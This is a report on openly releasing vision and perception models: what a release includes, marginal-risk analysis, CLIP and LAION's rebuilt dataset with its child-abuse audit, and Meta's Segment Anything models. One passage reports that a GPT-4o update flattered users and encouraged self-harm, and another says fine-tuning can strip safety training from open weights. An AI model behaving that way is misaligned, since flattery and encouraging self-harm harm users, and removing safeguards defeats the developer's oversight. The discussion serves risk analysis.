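# The Open Release of Capable Vision and Perception Models: Reasons, Withheld Components and Risks

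## What a perception model is and what its release includes

A perception model is a computer model that extracts information from images or video. Given a photograph, it can return labels, rectangles around objects, exact outlines, written descriptions or lists of numbers, but it does not generate new images. Developers train such a model on large collections of images, often paired with captions or with outlines drawn by human workers. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute its output. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model on their own computer without going through the developer. Meta, OpenAI, Google and many university groups have published the weights of perception models online. People use these models to sort photo libraries, measure tumours, guide farm machinery, watch streets and pick out vehicles in drone footage.

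A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, regardless of the licence or what else the developer withholds. The popular term "open source" implies that the training code and data are also available, under a licence with few conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, notes that most downloadable models do not meet that standard.

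### What the models return

As an example, a street photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 800 high shows a bus, three parked cars, a cyclist in a red helmet, a woman at a crossing and a bakery sign.

An image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. No single number means anything to a human reader, but the lists are useful for comparing photographs, because those with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. Software commonly measures this with the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way and is near 0 when they have little in common. A search program can rank a million street photographs by their likeness to this one by calculating the similarity for each. Some encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, come with a second network that turns text into comparable lists, so that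 typing "cyclist in a red helmet" finds the picture.

For each object it finds, a detector returns the four coordinates of a rectangle around the object, along with a label and a confidence score, such as "car, 0.94". Older detectors choose labels from a fixed list of categories. An open-vocabulary detector instead takes a short text and finds the objects that match it.

Segmentation identifies which pixels belong to an object. It produces a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the photograph (800,000 of them here), with a one for each pixel that belongs to the object. Adding up the ones gives the object's area in the picture. A rectangle around a leaning cyclist doesn't give that area because it also includes background. Depending on the model, the user indicates the object with a click, a rectangle or a typed phrase. Given a phrase, Meta's SAM 3 returns a mask for every object that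 fits it.

A multimodal model takes the photograph and a question as input and answers in text. It can read the bakery sign, guess the country from it, or explain why the cyclist has stopped.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work in the opposite direction, producing new images from text or an existing picture. A generator's output can itself be harmful, as with a faked photograph, whereas a perception model outputs information, and any harm comes from how someone uses it. Editing programs can combine the two by passing a perception model's mask to a generator, which repaints only the marked area.

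### The parts of a release

A developer can publish or withhold each of the following on its own.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Run the model, given code; copy it; train it further |
| Inference code | The program that applies the weights to an image | Get the same results as the developer, and build the model into other software |
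| Training code | The program and settings that produced the weights | Train the same design on other images |
| Training data | The images, with their captions, labels or masks | Search for bias, private pictures or illegal material; train a rival from scratch |
| Labelling pipeline | The models, software and worker instructions that turned raw images into labelled ones | Make a similar dataset for different objects |
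| Evaluation set | Test images with correct answers | Check the developer's scores and compare other models on the same footing |
| Hosted demo | A web page that runs the model on the developer's servers | Try a few images without hardware or programming |
| Technical report | The developer's account of design, training and results | Understand the method, and attempt a copy without the weights |

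The weights and inference code are enough to use the model. The other components in the table determine whether outsiders can check or rebuild it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts components along these lines into three overlapping groups: the model itself, the parts that help with risk analysis (data, documentation, evaluation results) and the parts that help with replication (training code, settings, the technical paper). Developers who withhold data and documentation are usually concerned about intellectual property, consent and privacy. With training code, they are also concerned about competition and misuse. Solaiman rated the replication parts a high misuse risk because people can adapt them to build harmful models.

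*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a grading scheme from the Linux Foundation, requires an "open model" to include at least the architecture, the final weights and some documentation, all under open licences. These let an outsider study, modify and redistribute the model, but not reproduce it or confirm everything the developer claims about it. For instance, published scores are too high if test examples were included in the training data, and nobody can find this out without information about that data (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024).

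### Degrees of access

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, described six levels of access based on generative systems from 2018 to 2022. The levels apply equally well to perception models. Only the developer has access to a fully closed model. A staged release widens access over weeks or months. With hosted access, the user submits an image through a website or app and gets a result. An API, an interface for other programs, lets outsiders build the model into their own products while the developer still runs it, counts the requests and can cut a customer off. A downloadable model runs on the user's machine, but some component is missing, often the training data. A fully open release includes every component.

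Downloadable models differ in how restricted they are. In a gated download, users must identify themselves and accept terms before getting the files. A custom licence, written by the developer, allows free use but forbids some uses or users. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows almost any use, including commercial and military use.

Weights released only to approved users can still leak, because researchers share files with colleagues and the developer cannot see them do it. In early 2023 Meta restricted its language model LLaMA to approved applicants, and the weights soon spread over file-sharing networks. Stability AI planned a staged release for Stable Diffusion in 2022, starting with a hosted version, but by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers gated access a somewhat useful barrier, which seems right for casual abusers but wrong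 for determined ones. Licence terms have a similar weakness. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang note in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that typically only the rights holder or its agent can enforce them, and that restrictive terms may drive users to a less restricted model.

Being allowed to download a model also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability from access and divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skill and licences) and utility (what the component is good for once it runs, including its languages and documentation). Its example of an expensive open model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. Even at reduced precision, running it takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000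 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At its original precision of two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes.

The same arithmetic gives two gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. Many image encoders and segmentation models are about that size or smaller, so they fit on a laptop. Nearly anyone who can download most perception models can therefore also run them, which is not true of the largest language models.

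How many people can use a model also depends on how easy it is to use, not only on whether its weights are open. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface makes a model accessible to people with little technical skill, including malicious ones, whether its weights are open or closed. A one-button phone app built on a closed model may give more people a capability than open weights on Hugging Face do.

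### What changes once the weights are public

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made users switch to it.

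Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can still remove a model. Casual users may then fail to find another copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a significant barrier for them. People who have already downloaded the model keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere.

The developer also cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. When the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can log requests, notice a customer who submits ten thousand photographs of faces, and close the account. Running a downloaded model privately lets a hospital segment patients' scans without sending them to another company, a benefit that Kapoor and colleagues note for confidential data in general. The same privacy hides a stalker's use of a model from the developer.

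Fine-tuning is the further training of a published model on new data, to specialise it or change its behaviour. A botanist can fine-tune a general segmentation model on a few hundred labelled leaves and get a good leaf model, at a small fraction of the original cost of training. The developer can't control what data others use, or count on trained-in restrictions to survive the process. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them laborious.

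This makes the steps taken before release especially important. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends widening access in stages for models of moderate risk and gives GLM-5.3 as an example. Its developer, Z.AI, first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened an API, and published the weights last. Z.AI co-authored the framework, so this is the company's account of its own conduct. Staged release gives the developer time to find faults while it can still correct them, but it doesn't protect against misuses that people think of only after the weights are public.

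### Why a mask leaves no place for a refusal

A chatbot refuses by answering with text such as "I can't help with that," and developers can train it to do so after certain requests. Multimodal models can be trained the same way. If a user asks for the name of a woman photographed at a crossing, a model with this training will decline and perhaps describe her coat instead.

A segmentation model can't refuse a request in words, because it outputs only masks, which are grids of ones and zeros. The closest equivalent to a refusal is a grid of zeros, which is also the correct output when the object is absent. A developer could train an open-vocabulary model to return empty masks for certain words, but users might get around this with a synonym, or by clicking on the object if the model accepts clicks. Honest users also couldn't tell whether the request had been blocked or the model had failed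 to find the object.

An image encoder's input reveals even less about the user's purpose than a typed question, which sometimes makes it clear. The encoder turns every photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers, and separate software later compares these lists. Someone tidying holiday pictures and someone searching a year of camera footage for the woman at the crossing could use the same embedding of her. Because the encoder's input is identical in both cases, no training could teach it to treat them differently.

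Operators of hosted services can add checks around any of these models, such as blocking words, scanning uploads and banning accounts. These checks are not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them off. Refusals trained into a multimodal model are slightly harder to remove, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training. Once the weights are public, the two kinds of model therefore differ less than they first appear to, because an abuser can remove the multimodal model's refusals with some fine-tuning and the segmentation model has none.

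Finally, a developer can limit what the model learns by filtering its training data. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never acquired. The evidence comes largely from language models and from filtering out knowledge of dangerous biology, and Casper and colleagues find it mixed. Filtering out a whole scientific field seems to work much better than filtering out a niche topic or a simple tendency. The defence may not carry over to segmentation, because a general model learns edges, textures and shapes that apply to everything, and a user with a modest set of labelled pictures can often teach it a category that the developer left out.

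### Marginal risk, and a car park

People could already do nearly everything an open perception model does, either with other tools or by looking at the images themselves. The useful measure is therefore marginal risk, the harm that an open release adds beyond what closed services and older tools already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing it, borrowed from threat modelling in computer security. The example below applies them to a harmless task, counting cars in aerial photographs.

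1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Suppose that a supermarket chain wants to know how much trade a rival is doing and counts the cars in the rival's car parks. It has one analyst and a small budget.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. The analyst can count by eye. Vehicle detectors with fixed categories are years old, and investors already buy car counts from firms that analyse satellite images.
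3. Describe the existing defences. There are hardly any, since a car park lies in plain view from the air. The practical limits are the price, sharpness and frequency of the photographs.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds something. Say there are 300 photographs with 150 cars each. At two cars a second the analyst needs 75 seconds per photograph, a little over six hours in all, and an open-vocabulary model might need minutes. The gain is a day's wages. Compared with a closed service it is smaller still, because no closed service has a reason to refuse to count cars.
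5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new. If anybody minded, sellers of aerial photographs could blur them or delay their sale. That would work against every model and against the analyst's eyes too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes anonymous cars and occasional photographs. With hourly photographs of one family's driveway the threat is a different one, and the work starts again at the first step.

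The marginal risk in this small exercise is close to zero. Published analyses of misuse are often less complete than this one. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies against their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven lacked the fourth step, evidence of added risk, and four lacked the sixth, a statement of uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues also analyzed two cases themselves. They found low marginal risk for the automated search for software flaws but considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, which suggests that openness alone determines very little about marginal risk.

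The paper acknowledges that its framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risk and cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The baseline is also a problem, because each new model is compared with a world that already contains the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable by itself. Ten releases could therefore all pass the test and still leave the public much worse off than before the first. Measuring from a fixed earlier date would avoid this, but it would also hold each developer responsible for harm that its rivals had already made possible.

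## CLIP and LAION: published weights, withheld training data

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI published its code and first weights in January 2021 but withheld the training data, about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. By August, the non-profit LAION had assembled a public dataset of the same size, and LAION and others later trained new CLIP models from scratch. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION's largest dataset. The case is good evidence about the benefits for a developer of withholding training data and the risks of publishing it.

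### How CLIP matches pictures to text

Older image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from hand-labelled pictures. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on pictures with captions that people had already written online.

The training is contrastive, meaning that the encoders learn to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Each step takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and computes the cosine similarity s_ij between every picture i and every caption j. A softmax then turns the scores of picture i into probabilities:

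p_ij = exp(t · s_ij) / Σ_k exp(t · s_ik)

Here t is a scaling factor, also learned in training and capped at 100, and the sum runs over all N captions. The loss for picture i is −log p_ii, which is small when the picture's own caption gets nearly all the probability. Each caption gets a loss in the same way, calculated over all the pictures, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two losses. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 correct pairings with about 1.07 billion wrong ones. They had first tried to predict the words of each caption, but picking the right caption from the batch was roughly twelve times as efficient.

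To classify a picture with the trained model, the user types some candidate captions. The code in OpenAI's *CLIP* repository multiplies the cosine similarity between the picture and each caption by 100, then applies the softmax to give each caption a probability. The table shows this for two photographs, with invented similarities.

| Candidate caption | Photo of a bus: similarity | Probability | Photo of a dog: similarity | Probability |
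|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a bus" | 0.27 | 86.7% | 0.16 | 24.5% |
| "a photo of a tram" | 0.25 | 11.7% | 0.15 | 9.0% |
| "a photo of a lorry" | 0.23 | 1.6% | 0.17 | 66.5% |

For the bus, the scaled scores are 27, 25 and 23. Subtracting the highest score from each and taking exponentials gives 1, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018. Dividing these by their sum, 1.154, gives the probabilities, so a small gap in similarity becomes a large gap in probability. The dog matches none of the captions, but the probabilities must still add up to one, so the model labels it a lorry with 66.5% confidence. The output depends on the list of captions as well as the picture.

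Classifying this way without further training is called zero-shot use. Radford and colleagues reported 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. That matched ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. CLIP's zero-shot classifier used none of those pictures. CLIP did poorly at counting objects, classifying satellite images and spotting tumours in tissue.

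### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI released the weights in stages. It published the first two models, files of 244 and 338 megabytes, in January 2021, and larger ones in March and July. ViT-L/14, with 428 million weights, came out in January 2022. The higher-resolution version that produced the paper's best results followed in April 2022. The biggest file was under 1.3 gigabytes. The published code loads the weights and computes embeddings. For training, the paper gives the settings and a page of pseudocode.

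OpenAI never released CLIP's training dataset. To build it, Radford and colleagues drew up 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each. OpenAI's *Model Card*, which describes the model's intended uses and limits, says the company crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. It also says the dataset was withheld because the company did not want anyone to base a commercial or deployed model on the data.

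The card also describes CLIP as a research output for AI researchers and puts every deployed use out of scope, commercial or not. Surveillance and face recognition are "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model", because testing norms and checks to ensure fair use were lacking. But OpenAI released CLIP under the permissive MIT licence, so these exclusions are only advice, which few people seem to have followed. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses CLIP's text encoder to process its users' prompts. The copy of ViT-L/14 on Hugging Face was downloaded 6.4 million times in a single month, though many of those downloads probably came from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. Open encoders also help attackers craft images that mislead other systems.

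### OpenAI's surveillance and bias tests

Radford and colleagues tested the uses that the model card rules out. They took 515 images from 12 sequences of surveillance video and had CLIP choose among at least six captions for each, such as "an empty parking lot". It chose correctly for 91.8% of the images. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one describing a red car when the car in the image was white, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time. The last two figures add up to 91.8%, which suggests that the model still recognised the kind of scene but often got the detail wrong. It did little better than chance on small features, such as whether a person stood in a corner.

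Radford and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could name celebrities using only what it had learned from captions in training. It was right 59.2% of the time when choosing from 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. Random guessing would be right 1%, 0.1% and 0.05% of the time. Nobody had trained CLIP to recognise faces. They expected later models to need fewer pictures of a person to connect a face with a name.

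They concluded that CLIP had little appeal for ordinary surveillance, since Google's celebrity recognition service was better at naming faces and free tools such as Detectron2 were better at finding objects. CLIP added risk in unusual uses for which no dataset existed, because using it requires neither training pictures nor much skill. This reasoning is close to the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed three years later, and the conclusion seems right for the model as tested.

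The surveillance tests were all zero-shot, but anyone with the weights can also train a classifier on CLIP's embeddings. In the paper's tests on FairFace, a set of face photographs sorted by race, sex and age, zero-shot CLIP assigned faces in the "White" category to the right race 58.3% of the time. A simple classifier fitted to CLIP's embeddings with labelled faces did so 93.4% of the time. A zero-shot test of an open encoder can therefore badly understate what a user with some labelled data could do. Delaying the release of the larger models also held back little capability. On the 100-name celebrity test, a model available to the public from March 2021 scored 52.8%, only 6.4 points below ViT-L/14.

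To test CLIP for bias, Radford and colleagues had it classify 10,000 FairFace pictures using labels for race and sex, plus "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the pictures overall, but to about 14% of those showing Black people and under 8% of those showing any other group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the pictures of men and 9.8% of those of women. White and Indian faces received crime-related labels most often, at 24.9% and 24.4%, compared with 16.4% for Black faces and 1.3% for East Asian faces.

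CLIP also gave a crime-related or non-human label to 35% of the children aged three to nine. When the researchers added "child" to the list of labels, the rate fell to 4.3%. The weights were the same in both runs, so much of the harm depended on the labels, and anyone who runs a downloaded model chooses their own. A developer can warn users about this, as OpenAI did, but can't fix it before release.

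### How LAION rebuilt the data

LAION's researchers wanted to study such models, but no public dataset was large enough to train them, as Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) noted in *LAION-400M*. They built one "in a community effort" from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They extracted the address of each picture along with its alt text, the short description that many websites attach for blind readers and search engines.

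Much alt text has nothing to do with its picture, so LAION used OpenAI's published CLIP weights to discard bad pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how LAION computed CLIP embeddings for each picture and its text, then filtered the pairs by cosine similarity. For LAION-5B, the larger dataset that followed in March 2022, filtering reduced about 50 billion pairs to 5.85 billion. By publishing the weights, OpenAI had made withholding its training data less effective.

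LAION could probably have built its dataset without CLIP, though the result would have been worse. Google researchers trained a similar model, ALIGN, on more than a billion image-text pairs from the web with only simple filtering by frequency.

OpenCLIP, an open project to reproduce CLIP, supplied the missing training code and trained new models on LAION's data. According to a copy of the project's documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms, a model trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, scored 78.0% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's best model scored 76.2%. Because the OpenCLIP model was larger, the comparison shows only that LAION's data were good enough to train a model of similar accuracy, not that they were better than OpenAI's.

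Withholding the dataset delayed copying but didn't prevent it. A public dataset of equal size appeared seven months after CLIP, and a better-scoring model took over a year. The main remaining obstacle was computing power. OpenAI trained its largest vision transformer, the design most later CLIP models use, for 12 days on 256 Nvidia V100 chips, and OpenCLIP used 384 of the newer A100 chips for a model of that size. A university group without a supercomputer couldn't repeat this training, but it could download the trained models.

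LAION could build a substitute for CLIP's withheld training data because pictures and captions were available on the public web, OpenAI had explained its method, and nobody had to pay workers to label anything. A developer whose training pictures were never public, or whose labels cost millions of dollars, should expect withholding its data to delay a substitute for longer.

### Abuse images among the links

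LAION-5B is a list of web addresses of pictures with their alt text, so anyone who wants to train on it must download the pictures from the original websites. LAION ran filters for illegal material before publishing the list, but 404 Media reported that members of its leadership had acknowledged in public chats that such material might get in.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit by its chief technologist, David Thiel. Thiel relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from image files. Child protection organisations keep hashes of known abuse images, so an auditor can check a picture against their lists without looking at it. Thiel used both exact hashes and PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose fingerprints still match after small changes to a picture. He found further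 candidates using classifiers and a search for similar images, and outside parties then verified them.

The audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the audit covered more than 32 million entries, about half of one per cent of the dataset, and the Stanford team called its count "a significant undercount". The researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the addresses to child protection centres in the United States and Canada.

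LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, as soon as it learned of the findings, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It complained that it had heard of the report from journalists, one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, since earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links before the press drew attention to them.

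Eight months later LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of LAION-5B's pictures from early 2023 and removed 2,236 matching links. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, and tens of millions of entries that its own classifier and keyword filters flagged as probably unsafe. LAION gates downloads of the new version and asks applicants for their affiliation.

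LAION's description of 2,236 as an upper bound is compatible with Stanford's "undercount" because the two claims refer to different things. LAION's figure is a ceiling on working links to material that its partners knew of in July 2024, and many of the 2,236 were probably dead by then. It does not cover abuse images that no organisation had yet catalogued, and exact hashes also miss altered copies. The true number in the original dataset could well be higher.

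### Weighing the audit against the spread

LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. Thiel's audit supports this, since LAION-5B's public image URLs let him check it for child sexual abuse images. Nobody outside OpenAI can check CLIP's training data this way. OpenAI's choice of websites may have kept such images out, but the public has only the company's account of that choice.

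Publishing the list also did harm, because for 21 months anyone could download it, follow its links and collect illegal pictures without knowing it. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full set would have such material unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION could withdraw its list but not other people's copies, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean when no central body hosts the pictures. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel called on people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned.

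When Re-LAION came out, Thiel praised the clean-up and asked for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that had been trained on the original data and could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway ML removed an old version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face that same week.

The pictures were already on the public web, where someone looking for them could find them without LAION. The dataset's marginal risk was that it put them on the computers of people who hadn't sought them out, and into the training data of image generators.

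LAION could have avoided much of this without keeping the data secret. It now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web check it against child protection organisations' hash lists, because filters alone are not reliable enough. Had LAION run this check before March 2022, it would have caught many of the links, but probably not all. In the 2024 clean-up, the British and Canadian lists matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, and the rest were found only with Thiel's hashes. About half of the known cases were therefore found through an outside audit of public data, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders inspect training sets. They could do so through a gated download like Re-LAION's, or on the developer's own computers, without making the links public.

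Since then, image encoder developers have differed on whether to release their training data. Meta released the weights of DINOv3 in 2025 but kept its training images private. CLIP's training data are still unreleased, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), and most community replications rely on open datasets, especially LAION's. The textbook lists removing duplicates and potentially malicious content as usual cleaning steps. A company that keeps its images private can run the same hash checks, but outsiders then have to trust its account of the result.

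## Segment Anything and DINOv3: public weights under stricter licences

Meta's Segment Anything models outline objects in images and video, and its DINO models turn images into embeddings. Meta has published the weights of every version. SAM (2023), DINOv2 (2023) and SAM 2 (2024) all ended up under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, but DINOv3 and SAM 3, both from 2025, have custom licences that forbid military uses. To get these two models from Meta, users must first fill in a form. Meta's exclusions are part of a contract, whereas OpenAI's exclusions for CLIP were only advice in a model card, so Meta's releases are a better test of whether such a rule works after download. The rule probably restrains companies that have lawyers, but few other users.

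### From one click to every named object

The first Segment Anything Model (SAM) came out in April 2023. When the user clicks on an object or draws a rectangle around it, SAM returns a mask of that object, so outlining three parked cars takes three clicks.

Meta also published SAM's training dataset, SA-1B, for research use only. It contains 11 million photographs and 1.1 billion masks. Meta licensed the photographs and blurred faces and vehicle number plates before releasing them. The blurring protects the people in those photographs, but the model can still outline faces and number plates in other pictures.

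SAM 2 (July 2024) extended this to video. The user clicks on an object in one frame and the model follows it through the clip, using stored features from earlier frames to find the object again after something has hidden it.

SAM 3 (November 2025) takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every object that fits. In a video, it also gives each object a separate identity. The user can also draw a rectangle around one dog to get masks for all the dogs (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). On its own, SAM 3 can't handle requests like "the second to last book from the right on the top shelf", so the team paired it with a multimodal model that breaks the request into noun phrases, checks the resulting masks and tries again until they seem right.

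Because SAM 3 accepts text prompts, a person no longer has to look at each picture and click on every object they want to find, as they would with SAM or SAM 2 alone. An H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, runs SAM 3 on a picture with over 100 detected objects in 30 milliseconds. At that speed, a script could search a million pictures for "red backpack" in a little over eight hours.

As of October 2026, the newest version was a March update that Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) describes as a drop-in replacement for SAM 3. It tracks up to 16 objects in one pass, whereas SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each. On an H100 chip, this raises the speed from 16 to 32 frames a second for videos with a medium number of objects. Ordinary video runs at 25 to 30 frames a second, so one chip can now keep up with a live camera.

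Meta released SAM 3D alongside SAM 3. *SAM 3D* (Malik, 2025) describes a model that reconstructs an object's shape, texture and position from a single photograph, and reports that people preferred its results to those of recent rivals by at least five to one. A second model, SAM 3D Body, estimates a person's pose and build, and was trained on about eight million images, according to The Decoder's *Meta's SAM 3 segmentation model blurs the boundary between language and vision*. SAM 3D has to generate the sides of an object that the photograph doesn't show, so it falls between perception models and generators.

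### How SAM 3 finds what a phrase names

SAM 3 has 848 million weights, few enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. It uses one image encoder for both a detector, which finds matching objects in a single picture, and a tracker, which follows them through a video.

The detector first turns the picture and the phrase into numerical features. A fusion network then adjusts the picture features according to the phrase. A set of learned "object queries" searches the adjusted features. Each query produces one candidate object, with a rectangle that successive layers refine and a score for how well the object fits the phrase. A last component turns the candidates into masks.

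In earlier designs of this kind, each query had to judge both what was in the picture and where it was. These jobs conflict, because recognising a thing often depends on the whole scene, while placing it depends on a small part. Carion and colleagues therefore added a presence token, a learned component that only estimates whether the named thing is in the picture at all. The queries can then take its presence for granted and concentrate on finding it. SAM 3 multiplies the two results:

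final score of object i = p(named thing is in the picture) × p(object i matches, given that the thing is in the picture)

Invented scores for a photograph of a cyclist in a red helmet illustrate the calculation. For the prompt "cyclist in a red helmet", the presence score might be 0.95 and the query's own score 0.9, which gives 0.86 when multiplied. For "cyclist in a blue helmet", the query might still score 0.8 because it matches a cyclist in a helmet, but a presence score of 0.1 reduces the result to 0.08. Carion and colleagues count only objects that score above 0.5 in their tests, so the second prompt would return nothing.

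CLIP often failed at this kind of distinction. SAM 3 seems to have improved on it mainly through training data that included hard negatives, which are phrases that nearly fit a picture but are wrong. The team scored how well the model could tell present things from absent ones, with 0 being chance and 1 perfect. Adding 30 hard negatives per picture raised the score from 0.44 to 0.68. In a separate comparison, the presence token raised it from 0.77 to 0.82 but slightly worsened the match between masks and objects.

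In a video, SAM 3 repeats three steps for each frame t, where P is the phrase, I_t the frame and M_t the set of masks:

1. M̂_t = propagate(M_{t−1}): the tracker predicts where the objects from the previous frame are now.
2. O_t = detect(I_t, P): the detector searches the new frame from scratch.
3. M_t = match_and_update(M̂_t, O_t): the software pairs predictions with detections that overlap and starts a new track for any detection left over.

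Tracks can drift, especially in crowds. SAM 3 suppresses a track that the detector has rarely confirmed over the last few frames, and it periodically replaces the tracker's prediction with a confident detection.

### Labelling four million concepts

Captioned images are common on the web, but images with every instance of a named object outlined are rare, so Meta had to produce them. Its "data engine" is a loop in which each version of SAM 3 helps label the data for the next.

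In the loop, one AI model proposes noun phrases for a picture and another draws the masks. A checker, human or AI, accepts or rejects each mask, then decides whether every instance has one. If some are missing, a human worker corrects the picture by hand, using the original SAM as a drawing tool. The work went through four phases:

1. Human checkers did all the checking, on randomly chosen pictures. SAM 2 and an existing open-vocabulary detector drew the first masks. This phase produced 4.3 million pairs of a picture and a phrase.
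2. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a multimodal model from Meta with public weights, on the human checkers' decisions. These AI verifiers took over much of the checking and roughly doubled the output. The team also began to generate hard negatives and retrained SAM 3 six times. It added 122 million pairs.
3. AI models searched for harder cases across 15 datasets. For rare things, the team drew on a catalogue of 22.4 million entries based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. This added 19.5 million pairs.
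4. The team extended the process to video and had people concentrate on crowded clips and tracking failures. It labelled 52,500 videos.

The main image dataset has 5.2 million pictures, 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. A synthetic set, which the mature engine labelled without human help, adds 38 million phrases and 1.4 billion masks. Meta says the AI models made labelling about five times faster for phrases with no match in the picture, but only 36% faster for phrases with a match.

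### How much better SAM 3 is

SAM 3 reached a mask average precision of 48.8 on LVIS, a standard test with about 1,200 categories, without training on LVIS, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier model. The paper's results table lists SAM 3's score as 48.5. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds and outlines more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

SAM 3 scored 54.1 on SA-Co/Gold, one of Meta's new tests, compared with 24.6 for the strongest rival and 72.8 for human annotators. The score combines mask quality with the ability to tell whether an object is present. LVIS probably gives a fairer idea of SAM 3's lead, because Meta designed SA-Co/Gold and trained SAM 3 on data from the same engine.

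SAM 3 does much worse on specialist images. Meta gives "platelet" as an example of a term it handles poorly. On RF100-VL, a collection of 100 specialised datasets, SAM 3 scored 15.2 without further training, slightly below the 15.7 of Grounding DINO, an older open detector. Fine-tuning with ten examples per category raised the scores to 36.5 for SAM 3 and 33.7 for Grounding DINO. A few labelled examples therefore matter far more in unusual fields than the choice between these two models.

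SAM 3 is no better than SAM 2.1, a September 2024 update of SAM 2, at outlining one object from a single click. Across 37 test datasets, SAM 3 scored 66.1 on this task and SAM 2.1 scored 66.4.

### What Meta published for each version

| Model | Weights | Inference code | Training or fine-tuning code | Training data | New benchmark | Licence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM (2023) | Public | Public | Withheld | SA-1B, for research only | None | Apache 2.0 |
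| SAM 2 (2024) | Public | Public | Public from September 2024 | About 51,000 videos public; some in-house video withheld | Video test sets, public | Apache 2.0 |
| SAM 3 (2025) | Gated | Public | Public | Withheld | SA-Co Gold, Silver and VEval, public | SAM License |
| DINOv2 (2023) | Public | Public | Public | Withheld | None | Apache 2.0, after some months under a non-commercial licence |
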